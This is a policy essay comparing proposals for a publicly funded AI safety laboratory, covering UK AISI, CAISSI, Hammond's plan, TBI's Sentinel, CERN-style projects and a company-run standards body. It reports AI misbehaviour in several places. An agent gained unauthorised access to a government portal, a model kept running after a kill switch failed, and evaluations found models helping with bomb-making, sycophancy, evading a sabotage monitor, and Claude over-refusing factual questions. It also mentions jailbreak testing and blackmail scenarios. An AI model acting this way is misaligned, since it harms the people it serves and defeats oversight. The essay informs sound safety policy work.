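# A public AI safety laboratory serving several private developers: proposals and requirements

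## What a public AI safety laboratory would do, and who does this work now

A public AI safety laboratory is a publicly funded body that does safety research, testing or tool-building for several independent AI developers and does not sell AI models. It would serve frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which would stay separate and keep competing. In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced a government institute that does part of this work.

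What such a laboratory can do depends largely on how closely its staff can examine a model. A tester with black-box access sends inputs to the model and sees only its outputs, much as a paying customer does. A tester with white-box access can also inspect the model's internal computation and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and alter it, for instance by removing its safeguards. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, judged that black-box access is enough for some jobs, such as developing tests and procedures for attacking a model to find its faults. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model computes internally, needs the weights, though perhaps not those of the newest and most sensitive model.

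### Research, testing and tooling

Safety research tries to establish why models behave as they do and how to make them reliable. *More compute, more capability*, a study that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published in the summer of 2026, is an example. Standard tests cap the computing power that an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) may use as it works. When the institute's researchers raised the cap, the capability they measured changed, as did the difficulty of the tasks the agents could solve and the speed at which the frontier appeared to move. A model that seems unable to do something dangerous under a tight cap may therefore manage it under a looser one, which matters to every developer that relies on such scores.

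Testing means running structured evaluations of what a model can do or how it behaves, before or after its release. The American institute, part of the Commerce Department, is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called CAISI until autumn 2026. In May 2026 CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, because a model that refuses a question about a weapon may still be able to answer it, and the evaluators want to know what a user could extract if the refusals fail.

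The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which set out the plans for UK AISI, warned that evaluations might miss the full extent of a model's capabilities and ruled out certifying any system as "safe".

Tooling covers software, test sets and filters that developers can use themselves. UK AISI's best-known tool is Inspect, which is open-source evaluation software. The UK government's founding paper also suggested secure ways to train a model further on sensitive data, and techniques for finding worrying properties in training data. A tool can be used more widely than an outside test, because developers can run it repeatedly on models that outsiders will never see. The three kinds of work also support one another. For example, the finding about computing caps is of little use until somebody changes the settings in the software that runs the tests.

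### Who does the work today

Most AI safety work happens inside the companies. The UK government observed in 2023 that the leading AI companies ran most evaluations of the most advanced models themselves, and that nobody outside the companies, including governments, could verify the results. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. These figures cover AI work in general, so they show who has the capacity to do safety work but not how much of that capacity the companies devote to it.

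This arrangement may have an advantage. Ho and colleagues thought safety research might go best close to AI development, where researchers understand the systems they are trying to make safe. They worried that a public project would draw those researchers away, and suggested dual appointments as a partial remedy.

Private evaluators form a much smaller group. METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, gets access to OpenAI and Anthropic models before release and publishes its findings. It also receives computing credits from the developers it works with, as Hatheway notes, and organisations without such relationships often cannot get full access. Demand for outside checking is growing. Six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026 have since agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of December to monitor model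 safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor hired by one company has no obvious reason to develop methods for that company's rivals.

Universities led AI research a decade ago. Academics now often depend on corporate partnerships for computing power, and Hatheway argues that this dependence influences which questions they ask.

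That leaves the government institutes. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, examined the British, American and Japanese ones and found a common pattern: they are technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI, they focus on evaluations, and they have no regulatory powers. They also recorded a persistent criticism that the institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, might compromise their impartiality.

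UK AISI is closest to the laboratory defined above, since it does research, tests models before and after release, and builds tools. CAISSI has a narrower job, concentrated on national security, and is in a weaker position. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer or a member of the public who wants to rely on CAISSI's findings has reason to care about both the lack of published research and the request to report to the White House.

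### Why companies may spend too little, and why they still spend something

The case for public money rests on the idea that safety knowledge is a public good, meaning that one party's use of it leaves no less for others and that it is hard to keep others from using it. A published method for making models more reliable fits this description well. Ho and colleagues say that AI safety may be underfunded by default for this reason, and *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) discusses the same idea at the international level.

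Suppose a method for detecting sabotage by an AI agent costs $10 million to develop, is worth $4 million to each of five developers, and would spare the public $15 million in harm. The total benefit is $35 million, so the work is worth doing. But a developer that pays for it alone loses $6 million, and its four rivals get the method free. In general, let *c* be the cost, *b* the value to each of *n* developers and *p* the value to everybody else. A single company will pay only if *b* > *c*, but society gains whenever *nb* + *p* > *c*. Public funding makes most sense for projects that meet the second condition but not the first.

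Two features of safety research make such projects likely. The first is how its costs and benefits fall. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that the research has upfront costs and consists mostly of intangible assets such as algorithms. Economists find that the benefits of intangible assets spill over to others more often than those of other assets. The paper infers that exploratory safety research is probably in short supply and calls public grants essential. The second feature is that the harm this research aims to prevent can fall on outsiders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a system that produces non-consensual intimate imagery, where the victims suffer psychological and social harm that the developer does not. Developers have even less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A company that spends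 heavily on reducing risk may also lose ground to one that puts speed first.

The main reply is that companies have strong reasons of their own to pay for safety, since they may face lawsuits and need customers who trust them. In the example, if courts made each developer pay for an equal share of the $15 million in public harm, the method would be worth $7 million to each one, still less than it costs. If a reputation for safety then brought in another $4 million of business, the value would reach $11 million and the company would fund the work itself. Public money spent on that project would mostly replace private money. However, liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm from its own models, but not from a rival's.

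It is hard to say how strong these private incentives are in practice. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The provider may invest less than would maximise either industry profit or the welfare of the whole market, because it does not collect the full value of what it spends. Frontier developers are in the provider's position whenever other firms build on their models, so the reply based on these incentives seems weakest for the companies that a laboratory would serve. But this result is theoretical and depends on how Tsoy models the market.

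The evidence on trust is thinner than its advocates suggest. Hatheway calls trust a prerequisite for large-scale adoption and cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 54 percent of respondents were wary of AI. That figure does not show whether wariness reduces sales, or how much extra business a safer model would win. There is no good direct evidence for the opposite view either. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market and drew instead on economic theory and studies of other fields. The public-good argument therefore gives a good reason to expect underinvestment in widely useful research, but does not show how large the shortfall is. It gives much less reason to subsidise work that mainly improves one company's product.

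It also does not prove that the remedy must be a laboratory. Governments could give grants instead. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes another option, in which the law requires AI companies to buy insurance from a mutual insurer they jointly own. The insurer would have reason to fund safety research, and the companies would in effect be in a joint research venture without merging.

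A laboratory needs some further advantage over these options, and the UK government's founding paper offers two. The paper claims that only governments can run some evaluations, because they require very sensitive national-security knowledge. A public body could also act as a trusted intermediary between rival companies, since competition law and worries about intellectual property limit what they can tell one another. Public funding alone would not secure either advantage, because the laboratory would also have to keep national-security secrets safe and persuade companies to share their own.

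### How it differs from a regulator, a national project and a merger

A public AI safety laboratory supplies findings and tools and leaves others to decide what to do with them, whereas a regulator can compel companies to act or stop them from acting. The UK government said that its institute was not a regulator and would not be responsible for release decisions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three American bills of late 2026, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, which would all set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model's release. SAFE would place government evaluators inside the companies and allow CAISSI to limit how fast capabilities grow.

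The SAFE proposal would combine both roles in one body. People disagree about whether one body should hold both. Hatheway objects that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. But a company may be less willing to show its unsolved problems to researchers who could halt its product. A government can keep the roles apart and still have a regulator act on the laboratory's findings.

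The laboratory would also be separate from any government project to build the most capable model. Ho and colleagues assign frontier AI development to one possible institution, a "Frontier AI Collaborative", and technical safety research to another, an "AI Safety Project" with its own computing power, engineers and negotiated access to the companies' models. In 2023 they thought that Britain's proposed Foundation Model Taskforce, the forerunner of UK AISI, might do safety research or even develop frontier systems. By that November the government had chosen evaluations, research and information exchange. A laboratory might still train small models for experiments, but trying to match the best commercial ones would require vastly more money and put it in competition with the companies whose secrets it held.

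A merger would end the developers' independence by placing their staff, methods and decisions under one management. One advantage is that it would weaken the pressure to release before a rival does. A laboratory would leave that pressure in place, so anyone who sees the race itself as the main danger will find it an incomplete answer.

When developers work separately, one may notice what another has missed, because they use different training methods and tests and employ people who disagree with one another. If one company's researchers conclude that a technique makes models reliable, researchers elsewhere can try it on a different model and report that it fails, and they have a commercial motive to check. In a merged company or a single national project, a mistaken belief about safety could spread to every leading model before anyone outside could question it. The same danger exists on a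 smaller scale if every developer replaces its own filter or test set with the laboratory's. A flaw in the shared tool then becomes a correlated error, a mistake that several developers make at once because they rely on the same thing. Developers would therefore do well to run the laboratory's tests alongside their own.

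## Comparing the proposals

Three of the main proposals for a public AI safety laboratory appeared in 2023, before Britain and the United States announced their institutes. A European think tank later proposed a public institution that would build its own models, and in 2026 the leading American developers began planning a body they would run themselves. These plans differ in host, budget and ambition, but the most important difference for somebody designing a laboratory is how its staff would get models to study, since the companies own the models and can usually refuse access.

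### The national plans

Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) makes the most forceful case for a national effort. The proposed project would have five functions. It would bring together the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols. It would build "air-gapped" government data centres, which have no connection to outside networks, so that a powerful model could not escape onto the internet. It would make the companies collaborate on safety research and require them to train and test risky models in secure facilities. It would give academics and other outside scientists testbeds for studying the internals of large models. It would also give the government a cloud platform for training models for its own use.

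Hammond's proposal would require the companies' leaders to join a public-private venture under officials at the Department of Energy or another civilian agency, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Access to models would therefore be legally compelled rather than voluntary, although he names no statute that would authorize this.

The venture would first sort AI work into three risk tiers, similar to the safety levels of biological laboratories. Green work uses or extends existing models and would continue as before; Hammond thought this covered nearly every commercial product. Orange work includes training models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best. Companies doing it would disclose their plans confidentially, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep their weights secret. Red work includes training runs so large that companies would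 have to carry them out in the government's secure data centres. The computing power a run needed would be a rough guide to its tier, and officials would lower the threshold whenever someone found a more efficient way to train. The disclosure rules would apply to every AI company under American jurisdiction, including those outside the venture.

Hammond's best argument for public money concerns experiments that companies have little reason to run. One is to train models to behave badly on purpose and study how they fail, which he considers too risky for a private firm. Another is to build a large model that sacrifices performance to be easier to understand. He doubts that any company would spend hundreds of millions of dollars on that. Interpretability work also takes a lot of labour. He cites a study in which OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the individual neurons of GPT-2, a much older and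 smaller model. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or 0.3 percent, got explanations that accounted for at least 80 percent of their behaviour.

Hammond also wants the government to train models far more powerful than companies can afford, so that it learns about their capabilities years in advance. This part of his plan is harder to defend. He accepts that such a training run might produce a superintelligence, and would rather find that out under controlled conditions. But the project would then be trying to build the most capable model in the world as well as serving as a safety laboratory. Hammond put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million and that of the original Manhattan Project at $24 billion in 2023 dollars, and he thought several billion would be enough to see what future models could do. Microsoft alone, however, planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure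 in 2025, according to *Building CERN for AI*, a plan from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. A government that spent several billion dollars could not expect to stay years ahead of companies investing on that scale.

A laboratory would not need to win that race to build the secure testbeds and the deliberately bad models. It could use existing models, provided somebody gave it the weights.

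In 2023, the Tony Blair Institute (TBI) proposed a British laboratory under the placeholder name Sentinel. It would test the most capable current models, develop ways to interpret and control them, and work out how to regulate them. Its researchers would keep some of their evaluations secret, because developers might otherwise train future models on the questions, which could let unsafe models pass. They would try to understand the most advanced AI capabilities without advancing them further. TBI worried that companies were concentrating too heavily on large language models, so the researchers would also explore other kinds of AI that might be easier to interpret.

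TBI suggested that companies could pledge to hand over their code and other details of their models, or that the law could require it if the approach won international support. Companies that cooperated would get rewards, such as public data for training new models. Participating governments could also refuse to buy any model above a certain capability threshold unless Sentinel had evaluated it. This purchasing rule would give a laboratory some leverage without a general licensing law, but only over companies that want government customers.

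The budget would have to be large. TBI's yardstick was DeepMind, which spent about £1 billion a year before its merger within Google, mostly on salaries and computing power. TBI advised the government to fund Sentinel only if it would provide enough money for the laboratory to matter globally. It also said that a technical expert should lead the laboratory, which should have strong information security and the freedom to hire and form partnerships quickly. The model for those freedoms was the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British funding body with unusually light administrative rules.

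TBI described Sentinel as the "brain" of a future British and international regulator, and hoped it would itself become the international regulator within five years. TBI reasoned that nobody yet has a settled theory of how AI models behave, so regulators have to keep doing research to know what to regulate. This is a good argument for close contact between research and regulation, but the five-year plan would give companies a reason to share less with Sentinel from the start. The institute that Britain set up stayed out of regulation.

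### A CERN for safety research, and a CERN that builds models

The international proposal closest to a public safety laboratory is the AI Safety Project of Ho and colleagues. It is modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor. The Safety Project would bring leading researchers together in one institution, with its own engineers and a large supply of computing power, to work on making advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse. The American and British governments, AI companies and civil society groups would probably have to start it, because countries differ in how seriously they take the risks. Membership would broaden later so that developers around the world would recognise its results.

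The project would publish what it learned about safety. Members could collectively own discoveries with commercial value or license them cheaply, which would give governments another reason to join. Ho and colleagues took this idea from CERN.

One of Ho and colleagues' two doubts about their own proposal was whether companies would grant enough access. A researcher inside the project might copy a model's weights, build an imitation by collecting its outputs, or learn enough about its design and training to reproduce it. Any of these could hurt the developer's business and spread a dangerous technology. They suggest limiting membership, dividing up information so that few people see all of it, and reviewing results internally before publication. Each measure has a drawback, since scientists find errors by checking one another's work, and it is harder to check an experiment on a model that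 nobody else may examine.

CERN is a weak comparison when it comes to access to models. Governments founded CERN to share the cost of equipment, and physicists who use its accelerators do not need a competitor's permission to study particles. A safety laboratory could buy all the computers it wanted and still lack the most important models unless their developers granted access. Several of the paper's authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so its warning about access comes partly from people whose employers would have to grant that access.

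Their other doubt was that a public project might draw safety researchers away from the companies. They thought this might be less of a problem if AI safety practice became institutionalised and separate from research and development. The project might also attract people who would not otherwise work on AI safety. The field would grow if most recruits came from physics or mathematics, but if most came from the safety teams at two or three developers, the public would be paying to move existing safety researchers to a new employer. None of the proposals estimates which is more likely, and a designer could reduce the uncertainty by limiting hiring from developers at the start.

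The Centre for Future Generations uses the name "CERN for AI" for a different kind of institution. Its plan, published in early 2025, is partly an industrial policy for Europe. The institution would study trustworthy AI, but it would also build large general-purpose models, develop applications such as software for managing electricity grids, and design hardware. The Centre says the institution should eventually be able to extend the capabilities of the world's most advanced systems. It would cost an estimated €30–35 billion over the first three years, funded mostly by the EU, member countries and private partners, with some income from licensing technology and renting out computing power. The initial members would be EU and European Economic Area states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Legally, it would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of research partnership that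 the EU treaties allow.

An institution like this would largely avoid the access problem, because its researchers could study models they had trained themselves. But it would also be a developer, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have good reason not to show their unreleased models to an organisation that licenses AI technology and hopes to reach the frontier. The institution's findings might also be less useful to them, since a flaw in a European model may not appear in an American model trained differently.

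The plan includes a good deal of safety research. At least 25 percent of spending on computing and staff would go to foundational programmes, which cover interpretability, systems with mathematical guarantees on their behaviour, and more reliable reasoning. If that minimum applied to the whole budget, it would be €2.5 billion to €2.9 billion a year, more than double TBI's benchmark for Sentinel. European governments that cared mainly about safety could fund this part alone and save most of the money, but they would again need access to someone else's models.

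Miles Brundage, who was one of Ho's co-authors and then worked at OpenAI, has since proposed his own CERN for AI. It would pool the resources of many countries and companies in a single civilian effort to develop AI, so it is also a frontier project and would end much of the independence that a public safety laboratory is supposed to preserve. For any plan that carries the CERN name, including the one from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, it matters whether its own staff would train frontier models, because the companies would then have to treat it as a rival or become part of it.

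### The body that the companies would run

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms, with funding from the industry and oversight from the government. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would fund the AI body, but independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. The body would test models for dangerous abilities in cyber attacks and biology, and for signs of deception.

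Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before being sold in the United States. The body would design the tests and work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on those that concern national security, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. A set of benchmarks would determine which models counted as frontier models, so start-ups and universities would mostly be exempt. The Indian Express' *Demis Hassabis says AGI could arrive within years* adds that frontier companies would be encouraged to publish details of their models, invest in safety research and help fix faults found after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body could also slow the industry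 down if necessary.

The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI backed the proposal within a day, and Elon Musk of xAI called it a good starting point. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed with the aim but wanted a different design. He had argued in June for a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google started to build a body weaker than either design. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the joint effort on 15 September. Nine days later, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information) reported that the three planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI,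 Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order to provide it had failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

As of early December 2026, the Authority still appears to be only a plan. Reports that it has formally launched come from a news aggregator, while better-sourced accounts describe an organisation that was still looking for a chief executive and had not settled its powers. It would be safer not to rely on its existence until there is a founding document or an announcement from the companies.

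*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese-language summary of The Information's report, gives the most detail about the Authority's work. The Authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how companies should carry out promises they have already made, and certify auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself or how it would divide the work with the Commerce Department's institute, then still called CAISI. Some thought the institute lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models and that the Authority should add to the institute's work. Meta and many open-source developers would probably be outside the first round of assessments.

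A company-run body has better access than a public laboratory because its founders own the models and can give its staff what they need without a treaty or a statute. The founders also understand the technical problems and can move quickly when they agree. But the companies being examined would pay for the examination and help decide what counts as passing. The Authority would copy FINRA's structure but leave out the government overseer that is meant to limit this conflict of interest.

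Competitors also face a risk. According to 李, some people in the industry feared that the new standards would become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers with no say in writing them. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that when Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, similarly warned that such requests could look like "moat digging".

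A standards body and a public laboratory could nevertheless work well together. Somebody has to invent and validate a test before a standard can require it. That work is slow and may produce nothing, and no single company gains much from doing it, so an industry body financed by its members may neglect it. A public laboratory could develop the tests and publish evidence of what they detect and miss. The Authority could then require its members to use the tests, and outsiders could judge from the evidence how demanding its chosen tests were.

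### National or international

A national laboratory could keep secrets more easily than an international one. Each additional member state brings in more people who could copy a model's weights or learn how a company trained it, which is why Ho and colleagues considered restricting membership of their international project. Tests of whether a model can help someone develop biological or cyber weapons may draw on classified knowledge that a government will share with only a few allies, if any. Even the Centre for Future Generations, which wants a broad European institution, would have that institution run its most sensitive programmes in-house with very little outside collaboration.

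An international laboratory's access to models would also depend on the government of the country where the developers are based. ITPro reports that in 2026 the White House temporarily banned exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of security concerns. A ban like this could suddenly end access for a laboratory in London or Geneva, even if it had a valid contract with an American developer. A British national laboratory would face the same risk, unlike an American one.

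National bodies are also quicker to create. Britain went from a proposed taskforce to an announced institute within a few months in 2023. International agreement on AI has been slower and has left out some of the most important parties. In November 2026, six countries and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which commits the companies to allow some independent testing. The American and Chinese governments had not signed, and neither had Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. Even if he succeeds, a laboratory would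 still need a site, a director and staff.

The argument for an international laboratory is mainly about legitimacy. People worldwide use these models and could suffer from their failures, so they have reason to object if one government decides what counts as safe. ITPro notes that foreign companies have no clear reason to submit to Hassabis's American standards body, except to gain entry to the American market. China has called for a global AI organisation open to every country.

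However, this argument is stronger for rules than for research, because rules bind people who had no say in them. If a national laboratory publishes a method for detecting sabotage by an AI agent, a scientist in Brazil or India can try it on another model and see whether it works. The laboratory can earn a good deal of trust abroad by publishing its methods and letting others repeat its experiments. Outsiders cannot repeat classified tests, so for those a small group of allies who check one another's work would be more convincing than one government alone.

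Chinese developers are the hardest case. Hassabis wants the same standards for every frontier model, wherever it was built, but TechCentral points out that he does not explain how a body based in the United States would make companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI submit their models. An international laboratory would not easily solve this. American developers and the American government would be very unlikely to let it hold the weights of the best American models if Chinese researchers worked there, but without those researchers, China would have little reason to regard it as more neutral than an American laboratory.

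Chinese developers could still take part without full membership. When one publishes its model's weights, a laboratory anywhere can download them and do white-box research without asking permission. The laboratory would learn nothing about the model before release, and probably little about the training data, but it could find dangerous capabilities and test whether a safety method works on a model from a different tradition. Chinese developers could use the laboratory's published tools just as freely. This exchange would not assure governments about models that Chinese companies keep private. For those, governments would need an inspection agreement, which no laboratory can replace.

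On balance, it makes sense to start with a national laboratory and open it to allies in stages. TBI recommended a similar plan, in which Britain would launch Sentinel at once and invite others to join, without charging them a premium or using membership as leverage in other negotiations. The British government now hopes to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing" during its G20 presidency, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Its members could share a laboratory's results even if they never shared weights. On standards, Ho and colleagues similarly argued that small groups of countries can deal with urgent risks first, while broad membership matters more for long-term consensus. The drawback of opening in stages is that countries that join late may find that the founders have already chosen the methods and leadership, and may decide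 to build something of their own.

### Whether enforcement should come first

Some critics would say that a laboratory of either kind addresses the wrong problem. In their view, developers already know about many of the risks and continue to release more capable models, and the real problem is that governments lack the power to make them stop or take more care. More research would give the companies better advice, but they could still ignore it.

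Events in 2026 support this objection. Fladgate cites reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI agents acted outside acceptable bounds. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for health statistics, which the public learned about when the prime minister disclosed it in September. The Australian government later called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. A company can report a break-in promptly without new science, but it may well need a legal deadline and a fine to make it do so.

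In November, Australia announced that it would legislate safety and security duties for frontier AI companies, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The companies would have to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide the technical expertise.

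The best reply to the objection is that a regulator enforcing the duty to allow independent evaluation has to know which tests to run and what result should count as a failure. UK AISI's finding about computing caps shows how easily this can go wrong. If the law required a test with a tight cap, every developer could comply and the public might be no safer. Hassabis's plan allows for this by making tests compulsory only after they have proved effective and robust.

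Safeguards raise the same difficulty. Fladgate reports that on 20 September 2026 an automated kill switch failed, and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A law requiring every developer to have a kill switch would not have helped, because this developer had one. Every developer needs to know why such devices fail and how to test them under realistic conditions, so a public laboratory would be a sensible place to study these questions.

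This reply is convincing where nobody yet knows how to measure or control a danger, but much weaker where a remedy exists and a company declines to use it. A government should not postpone rules on incident reporting or basic security until a laboratory has finished its research, and companies that don't want rules may call for more research as a way to delay them. A laboratory's designers can also use the objection to choose projects. If a developer could fix a problem with methods it already has, the money would probably do more good at a regulator.

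### The proposals side by side

Two further American proposals are a plan for a National AI Laboratory and a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy.

| Proposal | Host | Work | Source of model access | Funding | Relation to the companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond's Manhattan Project for AI Safety | US Department of Energy or another civilian agency | Safety research, secure testing and very large training runs | Legal compulsion | Several billion dollars of federal money | Companies must cooperate, and officials oversee the riskiest work |
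| TBI's Sentinel | British government, open to other countries | Testing, interpretability, control and alternative kinds of AI | Pledges, or a legal duty with international support | British public money, with £1 billion a year as the yardstick | Research partner that would later take on regulation |
| AI Safety Project of Ho and colleagues | International collaboration | Technical safety research | Agreements with developers | Collective contributions | Partner, with some researchers holding posts in both |
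| CERN for AI of the Centre for Future Generations | EU Joint Undertaking with partner countries | Foundational research, general-purpose models, applications and hardware | Its own models | €30–35 billion over three years, mostly from the EU, member countries and private partners | Partner to some companies and potential rival to frontier developers |
| Brundage's CERN for AI | Several countries together | One civilian effort to develop frontier AI | Its own models | Countries and companies | Companies pool their resources |
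| Hassabis's standards body | Private US body under federal oversight | Tests and standards for frontier models | Voluntary at first, then a condition of sale in the US | Developers | Companies pay, and independent experts hold a board majority |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Cooperation of its founders | Not announced | Companies run it without government oversight |
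| National AI Laboratory | US federal government | Public research on advanced AI | Would need agreements or a new law | Federal budget | Separate public body |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | US Department of Energy | Testing of advanced models | Legal duty | Federal budget | Companies must take part |

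## Choosing work that no developer can do alone

A public laboratory could easily spend its whole budget on work that OpenAI or Anthropic already does well. To avoid this, its managers can ask four questions about each task. Does it need models or data from several developers? Does it need knowledge that a government keeps secret? Does it need somebody neutral between rivals? Is it useful work that no company will pay for? If all four answers are no, the laboratory should leave the task to the developers.

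Developers can do a lot of everyday safety work alone. One example is reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI can measure sycophancy in its own models, controls the training that would reduce it, and has a commercial reason to try. OpenAI (2025) reported a substantial improvement in GPT-5. A public laboratory could have done little to speed up that improvement.

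A task that passes the test may still not deserve funding, because developers can sometimes meet the need by working together directly. A laboratory has to offer something that direct cooperation lacks. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists several ways developers could cooperate: testing one another's models, telling each other about incidents and near-misses, sharing computing power for safety work, and jointly building models to use in tests. He thinks direct cooperation allows a closer exchange of technical expertise than an industry body does, though fear of antitrust action may deter companies.

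### Running the same test on rival models

A government that wants to know which of five models is most likely to help somebody plan an attack needs a neutral tester. If each developer tests its own model in its own way, nobody can compare the results. If one developer tests all five, its rivals may suspect it of choosing a test that suits its own model.

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's publicly available models, without a public laboratory. Each company switched off some of the filters around its own models that would have interfered with the tests. They showed each other their results before publishing them on 27 August.

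*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. An automated agent built on Claude, Anthropic's model, played the users in thousands of simulated conversations, and Claude also scored the replies. Overall, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse when their instructions encouraged it. They gave detailed advice on making bombs and attacking sporting events, usually after a simple direct request. Every model except o3 had some trouble with sycophancy.

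In the other half, OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Without web access, they declined to answer up to 70 percent of difficult factual questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often but also made more things up.

These findings were useful to both companies but could not show whose models were safer, partly because each company had designed its tests around its own models. OpenAI's human testers had found some of their prompts by attacking OpenAI's models, and the company then reused those prompts on Claude. They may miss weaknesses that only Claude has. Anthropic had built its blackmail scenarios with Claude's known faults in mind and had to modify them before testing o3 and o4-mini.

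Anthropic's software also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. In the simulated conversations, it made them write tool commands as plain text, which they did not normally do, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6 percent of transcripts. A separate test measured whether a model could carry out sabotage without a monitoring model detecting it. The Claude models succeeded much more often, but Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to their own software, which discarded the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models between steps.

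Grading was also a problem. OpenAI tested the models with jailbreaks, prompts crafted to get around a model's safeguards, and an automated grader scored Claude slightly below o3 and o4-mini. When researchers read the answers themselves, they concluded that most of this gap came from the grader, which often missed refusals in which the model politely redirected the user instead of bluntly declining. Such errors can easily make equally safe models look different. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer to 2 percent of prompts, and the grader wrongly fails 1 percent of one model's safe answers and 5 percent of the other's. The models will appear to fail about 3 percent and 7 percent of the time.

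A neutral laboratory could avoid much of this. It could define what counts as a failure before testing, collect attacks developed against each of the five models, and run all of them on every model. Each developer could check that the testing software suited its model. Graders would not know which model had written an answer, and people would regrade a sample of each model's answers. This is mostly careful administration, but the developers would have to trust the laboratory with things they would not show a rival. Anthropic, for example, could not run any test that relied on the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

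The exercise also gives some reason to doubt that a public laboratory is necessary. Anthropic publicly reported that a competitor's model had done better than its own, so commercial rivalry did not stop it from being candid. Anybody who pays for access can compare models already on sale, as UK AISI does. Anthropic also describes a study in which its research fellows and collaborators at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on these scenarios without any public laboratory.

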